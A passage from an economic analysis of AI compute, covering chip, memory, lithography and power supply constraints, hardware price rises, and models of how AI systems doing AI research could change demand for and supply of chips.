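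Song discloses that AI tools helped extensively with the derivations, simulation code and writing, and that the proofs still need a final manual check before submission. The compute results hold up when worked through by hand. Firms that minimise costs split their spending between compute and other inputs in proportion to the exponents, which gives a rent of 1,000 divided by the square of productivity in the example above. The equation reproduces both ends of the uncapped simulation, at productivities of about 2 and 100,000. With a cap, the rent per unit is what buyers will pay for the last unit minus the cost of making it, as the paper's formula implies.

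The results still depend on the stock of compute being fixed. Song acknowledges that the predictions change if high rents lead people to invest in more capacity, so how long a rent on AI chips could last depends on how quickly manufacturers and data-centre builders can add capacity.

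## How fast the supply of chips, memory and power can grow

Adding computing capacity takes lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, factories that turn the silicon into processors and memory, and packaging, servers, buildings and electricity. A company can build a data centre in less than a year, but a chip factory takes two to three years. In 2026 the main constraint was chips, especially memory chips, although power was also short in some places.

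### What a gigawatt of chips requires

The industry measures data-centre capacity by the power the servers draw. Factories make many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, and the most advanced process that AI chips now use has the trade name 3-nanometre. Dylan Patel estimated early in 2026 that a gigawatt of Nvidia's new Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from the older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers.

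Each gigawatt needs all of these in roughly fixed amounts, so the scarcest one sets the total:

gigawatts of chips = the smallest of (3-nanometre wafers ÷ 55,000), (DRAM wafers ÷ 170,000) and the gigawatts that packaging, buildings and power can support

Suppose TSMC can supply enough wafers for 40 gigawatts of AI chips, but memory makers can supply enough memory for only 30. Output is then limited to 30 gigawatts, and an extra 3-nanometre wafer is worth nothing without the memory to go with it. Another 170,000 memory wafers would complete one more gigawatt, which rents for $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so chip companies will bid up the price of memory until memory makers receive most of the profit on that gigawatt.

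The Dutch company ASML is the hardest supplier to replace. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and cost $300 million to $400 million each. A 3-nanometre wafer passes through one of these machines about 20 times. Making all the chips for a gigawatt of computing capacity, including those on other types of wafer, takes about two million passes. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year. Patel therefore estimates that three and a half machines can supply the chips for a gigawatt each year. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $50 billion for the finished gigawatt of capacity.

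ASML could presumably charge much more, but Dylan Patel says in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that it has never raised prices by more than its machines have improved. He adds that TSMC raises its prices slowly while the memory makers raise theirs fast. SK Hynix, the largest memory maker, increased its revenue by 328% and its operating profit by 632% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026). Profit grew much faster than sales, so a good part of the price increase was rent. A scarce supplier that holds its prices down leaves this rent to other companies in the supply chain.

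The table lists the main makers and how long expansion takes. The times are mostly Patel's estimates, and the number of EUV machines comes from ASML (2026).

| Link | Main makers | Time to expand | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Several years, mainly because of the mirrors | Capacity of about 65 a year |
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel | Two to three years for a factory | Short |
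| Packaging | TSMC | Less than for a chip factory | No longer the main limit |
| Memory, including HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About two years for a factory | Very short |
| Data-centre buildings | Cloud companies and developers | Eight months to a year | Delays at some sites |
| Power equipment | GE Vernova, Siemens, Mitsubishi and more than a dozen smaller suppliers | Years for the largest gas turbines, less for small engines | Short in some places |

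### How the bottleneck has moved

Shortages have eased first in the parts of the supply chain that can expand fastest. In 2023 and 2024 the main limit was advanced packaging, in which TSMC joins a processor and its memory on a shared base. Packaging is much simpler than making the chips, so capacity caught up, and by 2025 the main limits were data centres and power. Dylan Patel says chips became the bottleneck again in 2026. He expects the supply of ASML's machines to be the bottleneck by 2028 or 2029, when chipmakers will have finished more factories to put them in.

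The formula allows only one bottleneck for the whole industry, but each company has its own. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia listed power, grid constraints, memory, other components and chip manufacturing as limits in April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026). Patel says Google had data centres ready but too few of its own chips to fill them, so it installed Nvidia's. Several other cloud companies had sold capacity in data centres that were behind schedule.

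### Why growth may slow from three times a year to 1.7

Dwarkesh Patel bases his forecast of slower growth on splitting the current yearly tripling into three factors:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (wafers taken from other devices) ≈ 3.0

The last factor disappears once AI companies have no more wafers to take, which leaves 1.4 × 1.2, or about 1.7.

The factor of 1.4 a year for better chips is cautious. Dylan Patel puts Nvidia's A100 at 312 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, and the Blackwell generation, four years newer, at 1,000 to 2,000 trillion, a gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times a year. Epoch AI's measure of performance per dollar, which also reflects prices, grew about 1.5 times a year. Useful output has probably grown faster, because Nvidia designs newer chips for less precise numbers and connects them better. Patel estimates that the chips installed in 2026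 deliver three to five times as much performance per watt as the previous generation, or 1.7 to 2.2 times a year if a generation lasts two years. If the factor for better chips were 1.8 instead of 1.4, growth without any extra wafers would be about 2.2 times a year.

ASML's plans support the figure of 1.2 for new factories. The company intends to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and is considering another 30% increase in 2028, to about 110. Chipmakers started 2026 with 250 to 300 machines, so adding this many would increase the total by roughly a quarter each year. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that ASML sold 17 in the third quarter, which is in line with the plan for 2026.

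Dylan Patel had expected ASML to make only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. Under its own plan, ASML may reach that rate about two years sooner. At first this would make little difference to chipmakers' total, because they already own so many machines. By the end of 2028 they would have about 535 under ASML's plan and about 510 under Patel's forecast.

ASML aims to expand without building new clean rooms, the dust-free halls where it assembles its machines, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). That removes one delay, but suppliers could cause others. Each machine needs about 18 mirrors from the German optics company Carl Zeiss, which makes them in small numbers with few specialists. Patel said in August that Zeiss had only recently accepted that it needed to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year, and only by the end of the decade.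 ASML would need them two years earlier to reach its figure for 2028.

The factor of 1.8 for wafers taken from other devices is bound to fall. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI's share of 3-nanometre wafers to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027, a factor of 1.43. Going from 86% to 100% would add a factor of only 1.16. If the rise to 86% takes a year, total computing power would grow about 2.4 times that year, at most 1.95 times the next, and then 1.7 times.

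AI companies may be able to take wafers now used for other products, though. Apple used most of the 3-nanometre output in 2025 and is moving to a 2-nanometre process, which AI chips will eventually use too. Dylan Patel predicts that the world will add 70 gigawatts of compute in 2028. At 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, that would occupy about 245 machines, roughly half of those in use. The rest would still be making chips for phones, computers and ordinary servers.

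Outbidding those users may not be enough to get their wafers. Patel says TSMC prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary processors, whose business grows more slowly than AI chips but is steadier. Converting a factory between processors and memory also takes a long time, because the two need different equipment.

For the other years, Dylan Patel forecasts 30 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 90 to 100 in 2029. If chips also improve 1.4 times a year, the capacity added in 2027 will have 2.3 times the computing performance of the capacity added in 2026. The same ratio is 2 for 2028 and 1.8 to 2 for 2029. This agrees fairly well with the slowdown Dwarkesh Patel predicts, but it is weak confirmation because he also uses SemiAnalysis' models.

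Growth in the total stock of compute would slow more gradually than growth in annual output. Suppose output has tripled every year for a long time and then grows only 1.7 times a year. The stock still grows 2.1 times in the first year, 1.9 times in the second and 1.8 times in the third. Slower growth would still strengthen the accounting argument for higher compute prices. If an AI company's revenue grows tenfold while its compute grows 1.7 times, changes in the price of compute, the margin and the inference share must together account for the remaining factor of 5.9, compared with 3.3 if its compute had tripled. A leading company could reduce that factor by taking a larger share of the world's new chips.

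### The memory shortage

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked next to the processor. Each HBM stack in Nvidia's Rubin moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, 20 to 40 times as much as ordinary DRAM could move across the same stretch of the chip's edge. HBM needs more wafer area to reach that speed, so a wafer of it stores only a quarter to a third as much data as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Every extra gigabyte of HBM therefore leaves three or four fewer gigabytes for phones and computers.

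Consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand early in 2026, so memory makers had plenty of capacity left to switch to AI. SemiAnalysis expected annual smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion to about 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027, with the largest cuts among cheap models. Console makers have raised prices. International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Raises the Seven-Year-Old Shield TV Pro by $100 to $299* (2026) reports that Sony now lists the PlayStation 5 Pro at $899.99, $200 more than at its launch in 2024.

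Memory is in short supply because manufacturers stopped building factories during the glut of 2023. Prices recovered slowly, the companies took another three to six months to start building, and a new factory takes about two years to complete. Dylan Patel therefore expects no significant new factory space before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers are increasing output at existing sites, and Micron has bought a Taiwanese factory that used to make less advanced chips.

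Forecasts of when the shortage will end range from 2027 to 2030:

- **After 2027.** The research firm TrendForce expects supply to stay tight through 2027, according to The New Indian Express.
- **2028 at the earliest.** Samsung expects the shortage to last until at least 2028, Channel 24's *SK Hynix сказали, коли закінчиться дефіцит оперативної пам’яті* reports.
- **After 2030.** SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, because the newest processes are difficult and factories take so long to build.

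TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* (2026) points out that memory makers want investors to believe in their future profits. SK Hynix predicted a shortage through 2030 while announcing record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Its long-term agreements with customers are better evidence than its prediction, since they already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Some of the customers may be hoarding, as renters of GPUs did in 2026, but they have committed to buying.

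The memory shortage could end earlier because memory makers are now spending so much. ASML's sales of equipment for memory factories should rise by about 75% in 2026. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that investors had already begun to worry in July that this much spending would lead to oversupply. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also raises the risk of overcapacity. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, reports that by the end of October both companies were still telling investors the shortage could last for years despite the extra investment.

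A shortage through 2027 is very likely, since companies cannot finish many new factories before then. The forecast for 2030 is much less certain because it depends on demand staying ahead of all the capacity due to open from late 2027, and memory makers have misjudged demand badly before. One $13 billion SK Hynix plant will not open until 2030, when there could be a glut.

### What buyers pay for the hardware

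Nvidia has told some of its largest customers that AI systems with its Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips will cost over 15% more if shipped from early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune, *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). Nvidia did not announce the increase publicly, and Bloomberg's sources are anonymous. Novaknown's *Nvidia Told Major Customers AI Systems Will Cost 15% More* (2026) notes that nobody has published a list price or shown how much of the increase comes from Nvidia's own chips rather than from the memory, storage and networking in each system.

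Higher memory prices could account for the whole increase. Dylan Patel says about 30% of the big technology companies' investment in 2026 goes on memory. If memory makes up 30% of the cost of a system, a 50% rise in memory prices adds 15% to that cost. Patel expected memory prices to double or triple again, which would add much more. Nvidia's customers may therefore still face further price rises from memory, although long-term supply contracts delay them.

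In the earlier illustration, a 15% increase raises the price of a chip from $30,000 to $34,500 and the full cost of a GPU-hour by 11%, from $1.71 to about $1.90. Companies that bought early avoid this increase. CloudPe, an Indian cloud provider, told The New Indian Express that it had bought many of its GPUs before prices rose and that its customers benefit. It still expected cloud GPU prices in India to rise by 15% to 20% over 12 to 18 months.

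Small buyers have faced larger increases. Nvidia's American online shop lists the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, at $16,000, up from $13,250 earlier in 2026 and about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025. That is an 87% rise in under two years. Large technology companies can protect themselves with long-term supply agreements, but a research group that needs two cards has to pay the listed price.

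### Electricity and buildings

A shortage of power is much easier to work around than a shortage of chips because there are many ways to generate power. Dylan Patel estimates that the three makers of the most efficient large gas turbines, GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi, can produce about 60 gigawatts a year. That is too little for data centres alone, since 50 gigawatts of new servers in 2027 would need 60 to 65 gigawatts of power, including cooling and other losses. But SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment with orders for hundreds of gigawatts. Data-centre developers are also using ship engines, converted aircraft engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries.

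Patel expects about half of the new capacity at the end of the decade to have its own power on site, which avoids the wait for a grid connection. On-site power usually costs more. The most efficient gas turbines cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, and alternatives can cost up to $3,500. The difference is up to $2 billion per gigawatt, or 4% of the $50 billion total cost. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power adds only about ten cents to the $1.40 an hour it costs to provide an H100. A shortage of power can delay a project, but it has little direct effect on the cost of compute.

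The grid also has unused capacity. Utilities build enough power plants for the hottest days of the year, when demand is 10% to 20% above average, and many of those plants sit idle the rest of the time. Patel argues that data centres could use about 20% of the American grid, or 200 gigawatts, if batteries or small gas plants covered the peaks. He admits that regulations make this difficult, so the figure is more a technical ceiling than a forecast.

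Workers may be harder to find than turbines. The 1.2-gigawatt data centre that Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people at its peak. At the same rate, 50 gigawatts under construction would need more than 200,000 workers. Dwarkesh Patel puts the number of electricians in the United States at about 800,000, and not all of them could do this work. Builders can reduce the number of workers needed on site by ordering large finished sections, such as a whole row of servers with its cooling and wiring, from factories in Asia. Dylan Patel expects this to help a great deal, though companies that try it early may face delays.

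Local opposition has made Patel's confidence about data-centre construction look less secure. Early in 2026 he said developers could avoid much red tape by going to Texas. In August he named Texas as one of the places holding up construction, with moratoriums on data centres. He said New York was banning them, and Ohio was trying to make developers pay the property tax of everyone within a certain radius. On-site power lets a developer get around a pause on new grid connections, but not a ban on the building. Patel expects such measures to reduce supply and raise costs.

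Developers can respond by building elsewhere. Patel lists Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India as places where construction is speeding up, although more than 70% of AI data centres are still in the United States. The export rule of November 2026 left some Asian data centres short of customers while American states were restricting construction. But some customers cannot move, because they need their chips in one place or have to keep sensitive data in a particular country.

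### What can change within a year

No chip factory started today will be running in a year. The supply of chips can grow faster than planned only if AI companies take more wafers and memory from other industries, or if everyone gets more out of each chip, for example by installing it sooner. Patel says some cloud companies take six months to get new GPUs running, which wastes a tenth of a chip's five-year life, and that about 15% of Blackwell chips have to be removed for repair or replacement. Ready-wired racks can save some of this time.

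Chip owners can also make up for scarce chips by running each one at higher power. AI chips draw about one watt per square millimetre of silicon. Doubling that might give 20% more performance from the same wafer, with more elaborate cooling. This makes sense where the chips cost far more than the electricity, as they usually do, but not where electricity is short.

Customers could also accept slower answers. Patel estimates that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model to a quarter or a fifth by running it at about half the speed, because a chip can serve more users at once if each waits longer. He says Anthropic does not offer this because nobody wants a slow model. But people who choose speed when a chip costs $3 an hour might accept a slower model at $28.50, particularly for work that can run overnight. Compute may therefore have more substitutes than Dwarkesh Patel thinks,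 though slower answers would help little with urgent work.

### What can change within three years

By the end of 2029, the memory factories now under construction should be open, and ASML should have delivered several hundred more machines. A glut is most likely then, because the orders placed during the 2026 shortage will all have arrived. Some of the expansion may not happen, because ASML has not committed to the increase for 2028 and tighter credit may force neoclouds to order fewer chips.

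Other manufacturers could meet some of the demand that now falls on TSMC. Intel now makes some of its laptop processors in volume with High-NA EUV, ASML's newest and most precise type of machine, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). The announcement covers only certain layers of one Intel product, so it does not show that Intel can make large AI chips as well as TSMC. But it means that a second company has a working leading-edge process and a reason to look for customers.

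Older factories would add less AI computing power than their size suggests. The industry has a great deal of 7-nanometre capacity, which could make AI chips without competing for 3-nanometre wafers. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether such chips might do about half as much per wafer, a tolerable loss in a shortage. Dylan Patel replied that large models run across hundreds of chips and lose speed whenever data passes between them, so many small chips are much worse than a few large ones. He puts Blackwell's advantage over the H100's generation at about 20 times when running two Chinese models at a fairly high speed. But both generations use the same class of manufacturing process, so that advantage comes more from better design and networking than from newer factories, and some of those improvements would work on a new 7-nanometre chip. He accepts that companies might use the old factories if computing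 power became valuable enough.

China could add to the supply. Patel expects its factories to supply 5 to 10 gigawatts of AI chips in 2028 and thinks China could reasonably add 50 gigawatts in 2029, some of it with foreign chips. If most of the chips were domestic, he thinks the 50 gigawatts would be equivalent to only about 20 gigawatts of American chips, which is still a fifth of what he expects the world to add that year. Chinese chips would mainly serve Chinese companies, which would then have less reason to rent Nvidia chips abroad.

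### What can change within ten years

Over ten years, companies can expand every part of the supply chain, including production of the mirrors for EUV machines. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many, since ASML needed five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production. On that timetable, ASML could have a serious competitor by the mid-2030s. Elon Musk wants to build a factory that processes a million wafers a month, more than any in existence. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two but would struggle to develop the manufacturing process, which depends on knowledge TSMC has built up over decades.

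Memory makers are also working on DRAM with many stacked layers of cells, which would store much more data for each pass through an EUV machine. They plan to introduce it around the end of the decade, but they would have to refit their factories. Expansion could speed up further if AI and robots learn to build factories. Data centres in space would not ease the shortage, because they need the same chips, and Patel does not expect them this decade.

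The incentive to expand is very large. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that spending $6 billion on a chip factory adds enough capacity to make a gigawatt of chips every year, and that a gigawatt can earn an AI company $100 billion a year. Over five years, the accumulating chips would bring in about $1.5 trillion. At Anthropic's best reported rate of $50 billion per gigawatt, they would still bring in $750 billion, before paying for data centres, electricity and research. Dylan Patel agrees that returns like these will eventually draw in investment, but he does not expect it to transform the supply chain in the next three years, because money is short and suppliers who have lived through earlier busts plan for less demand than the AI companies forecast. He guesses that chip production might catch up by 2035.

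## What changes when AI systems do AI research

Most forecasts of the price of compute assume people will keep doing AI research and building chip factories. If AI systems take over the research, companies will want many more chips to run those systems. If AI systems also learn to design chips and run factories, the supply of chips could grow much faster too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says present trends point to an AI that designs its own successor, "given enough compute", but that AI has not reached that point yet.

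### Why research needs compute twice

AI research requires labour and chips. The labour consists of thinking of ideas, writing code and interpreting results, and the chips are used to test the ideas by training trial models. An AI system that takes over the labour also runs on chips, so a company has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments.

The value of the experiments' chips depends on how easily labour can replace them. A careful researcher might get by with fewer tests, or might produce more ideas that all need testing. Economists describe both possibilities with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

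research output = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity

Compute here means only the chips that run experiments, and the halves in the formula give compute and labour equal weight. One unit of each produces an output of 1. If AI multiplies the research staff, so that labour rises to 10 while compute stays at 1, the increase in output depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output is 2 × 10 ÷ 11, or about 1.8. At 2, r is ½ and output is about 4.3.

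| After labour rises from 1 to 10 | Elasticity 0.5 (complements) | Elasticity 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Research output (was 1) | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| Marginal product of compute (was 0.5) | 1.65, a 3.3-fold rise | 1.04, a 2.1-fold rise |
| Compute's share of output (was 50%) | 91% | 24% |
| Largest possible rise in marginal product | Fourfold | No limit |

The marginal product is the extra output per unit of compute when a little more is added, and the share is the fraction of output that compute would receive if each input earned its marginal product. Extra labour makes compute for experiments more valuable in both cases. When labour and compute are complements, compute's marginal product rises quickly but levels off at four times its starting value, because even unlimited labour cannot raise output above 2 with one unit of compute. When they are substitutes, it rises more slowly at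 first but overtakes the complements case at about 44 units of labour.

The table treats labour as free, but AI researchers need chips to run. Suppose a company has two units of compute to divide between experiments and AI researchers. At first one unit of compute supplies one unit of labour, and an even split gives an output of 1. Then better software makes each AI researcher ten times as productive. At an elasticity of 0.5, the best split gives 76% of the chips to experiments, and output rises to 2.3 times its original level. At an elasticity of 2, the best split gives 91% to the AI researchers, and output rises to 5.5 times its original level. Easy substitution therefore lowers the demand for experiments without lowering the value of chips, because the chips can run AI researchers instead.

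Companies won't necessarily pay more for chips just because each chip produces more research. A company with a fixed research budget could spend the same amount on chips and get more done. It could also shift money from researchers' salaries to chips, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Moving all of it would raise the company's chip spending by half at most. Chip spending would rise much more only if research became so profitable that companies expanded their budgets.

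### Can researchers replace experiments?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee.

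The first calculation gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when salaries rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. On this estimate, compute and labour are substitutes, and a growing number of AI systems doing research could speed up progress without many more chips for experiments.

But the largest models were growing too. If a company has ten times as much research compute but its best model also takes ten times as much to train, it can run no more full-size tests than before. Whitfill and Wu's second calculation therefore counts experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than salaries, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers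 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and estimated many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources. Their staff numbers include people who do no research. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The first calculation therefore measures training compute per employee, which grew partly because companies wanted bigger models. The second is affected more, because the assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant.

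The first result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu measure the price of compute. A different method lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and labour mild complements. They call the estimates qualitatively similar, but the two have different implications in their own theory. AI could keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed number of chips if the elasticity is above one and ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. With an elasticity below one, the shortage of experiments eventually stops the acceleration, unless each discovery makes the next one easier, which they consider implausible.

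AI systems that do research could also change the elasticity by getting more out of small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, the same chips could test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu treat this predictive ability as fixed. An AI that improved it would weaken the argument for expecting a shortage of experimental compute, even if full-size experiments and labour are strict complements.

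### Does the research loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human staff. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, and multiply three effects:

strength of the loop = return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

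They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithms became three times as efficient each year while the staff and chips devoted to research also tripled. They put the last effect at 6.5, so a threefold gain in efficiency raises the index by about seven points. The loop sustains itself if its strength is greater than 1, which requires each point to add about 15% to research effort. Seven increases of 15% nearly triple the effort, roughly enough to deliver the next threefold gain in efficiency.

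Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that its Claude models made them four times as productive, whereas studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. The index rose by 16 points over about the same period, and 16 compounded gains of 9% multiply productivity by about four. At 9% per point, tripling efficiency multiplies research effort by only about 1.9, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. AI would still speed up research, but progress would slow if companies stopped adding chips and people.

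The fourfold figure is the employees' own guess, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over a period when AI's help was increasing, so the latest points may be worth more. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, two members of the team call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the question more finely balanced. His model, published in October, separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a chip produces on those tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and if only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do hold up the research. A lasting acceleration with fixed chips and staff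 therefore requires both to improve quickly.

Efficiency has grown about 2.5 times a year and the research workforce about 2.4 times, which gives a return of 1.07. At that rate, doubling the total research done makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the loop going. The return on capability is 3.45, which leaves a wider margin. Tadepalli bases this figure on the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he estimates that each doubling automates 60% of the work that still required people.

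When Tadepalli varied the uncertain numbers across 200,000 random trials, progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. He warns that 49% is not the probability that this will happen. A more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of trials, so how efficiently AI runs matters more than which tasks it can do. His model also leaves out the compute used for experiments. If experiments and labour are complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second calculation, the loop could stall even when both of his conditions hold.

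The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps researchers now, while Tadepalli asks what happens once AI can do almost all the tasks. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself today and still become strong enough later.

Compute could become more expensive long before then. Tadepalli's equation shows why, assuming that AI can supply ten times as much labour as the human staff and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. When AI can do half of the research tasks, doubling its compute raises research output by only 5%, because human labour limits progress on the other half. Once AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same doubling raises output by 80%. Companies might therefore see little reason for years to buy chips to run AI researchers, and then want a great many at once.

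### How AI companies divide their compute

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million (9.6%) went to the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. Final training's share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax, which spent far less in total.

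Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final training runs from the size of the models, an assumed rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and a guess at how heavily the chips were used. Final training's share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12% without the company's video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. But final training would have to cost more than twice the estimate to make up most of the spending at MiniMax, and at least four times as much at Z.ai or OpenAI. The results also undermine Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one part research to three parts training. Whitfill and Wu use only changes over time, so a wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

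Anthropic released more recent figures in October 2026, when it published its accounts before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. No more than 27% went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier, and at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The filing doesn't separate those three, so readers can't tell from it how much compute Anthropic's AI researchers use.

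These accounts help test Dwarkesh Patel's argument that revenue is outgrowing compute. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold in a year, from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion, while its compute bill rose 3.8-fold. The share of compute serving customers fell, so revenue outgrew compute only because the margin rose. Each dollar of compute for customers brought in $1.14 in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 in the first half of 2026, when the margin was 85%. Evans' figure of 40% to 50% is too low for Anthropic, and Patel's guess of more than 80% was about right, although the company keeps 66% after payments to sales partners and marketing.

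If revenue outgrew compute by another factor of 3.3, the margin would have to reach about 96% to fill the gap alone, which is hard to believe. But Anthropic has more chips it could move from research to customers than Patel assumed. If there were enough buyers, it could close the gap at present prices by raising the share of its chips that serve customers from 27% to 89%. The price of compute therefore depends partly on how much the company wants to keep its chips for research.

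Anthropic seems to place a very high value on chips for its own research. It told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, yet it kept about two-thirds of that compute for training, research and internal use. At the average rate customers paid, it gave up almost $7 of sales for every dollar of compute it kept. The true figure was probably lower, because extra customers might have paid less, and a company selling shares has reason to advertise unmet demand. This is still good evidence that chips can be worth more to an AI company for research than for serving paying customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless AI takes over its own development.

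No company has published the share of its research budget that goes to running AI systems as researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. It may have ended anywhere from a tiny fraction to most of the total, so OpenAI's figure shows very fast growth but not how many chips the work uses.

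Competition for chips between AI researchers and their experiments may become easier to see as AI agents need less computing power to run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the total computing capacity of the world's chips had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much work by agents. If experiments need as much computing power as before, a company that keeps dividing its chips between agents and experiments in the same proportion will have more and more AI researchers waiting for each experiment.

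### AI that designs chips and builds factories

AI research could eventually make compute cheaper as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that once AI supplies as much research labour as people do, a century's worth of technological progress will take less than a decade, and industry will probably expand explosively too. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) also expects abundant AI to speed up technology outside AI and the production of ordinary goods. Chips would be among the first products worth making more of, because the AI doing this work runs on them.

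The quickest improvements come from software, which can make existing chips do more without a new factory. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found better algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. Such gains can add up, but some have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's speed, perfect code can at most double its output.

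An AI that designs better processors can increase computing power without more wafers, which factories cannot supply quickly. If AI raised the yearly gain from better chips from Dwarkesh Patel's figure of 1.4 times to 2 times, computing power would grow by a factor of 2.4 a year instead of 1.7, even if companies built factories no faster. The new designs would still need testing and months of manufacturing, and they would not improve chips already in use.

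Factories are harder to speed up. Suppose one takes 30 months to build, six for planning and 24 for construction and installing machines. An AI that did all the planning in a day would shorten the project by only a fifth. Even if robots then halved the time needed for the physical work, the factory would still take about a year. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same problem in AI software. If training depends on two algorithms that use the same amount of computing power, making one of them infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole.

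Robots are central to the argument for an industrial explosion. At present, a country that keeps building factories eventually runs short of people to work in them, and the return on new factories falls. If robots could do all the work, including making more robots, each round of investment could enlarge the next. Suppose $100 of robots and factories produces $40 of goods a year after paying for power and materials, and $20 of that replaces worn-out equipment. If the owners invest the other $20 in more equipment, the stock grows by 20% a year and doubles in a little under four years.

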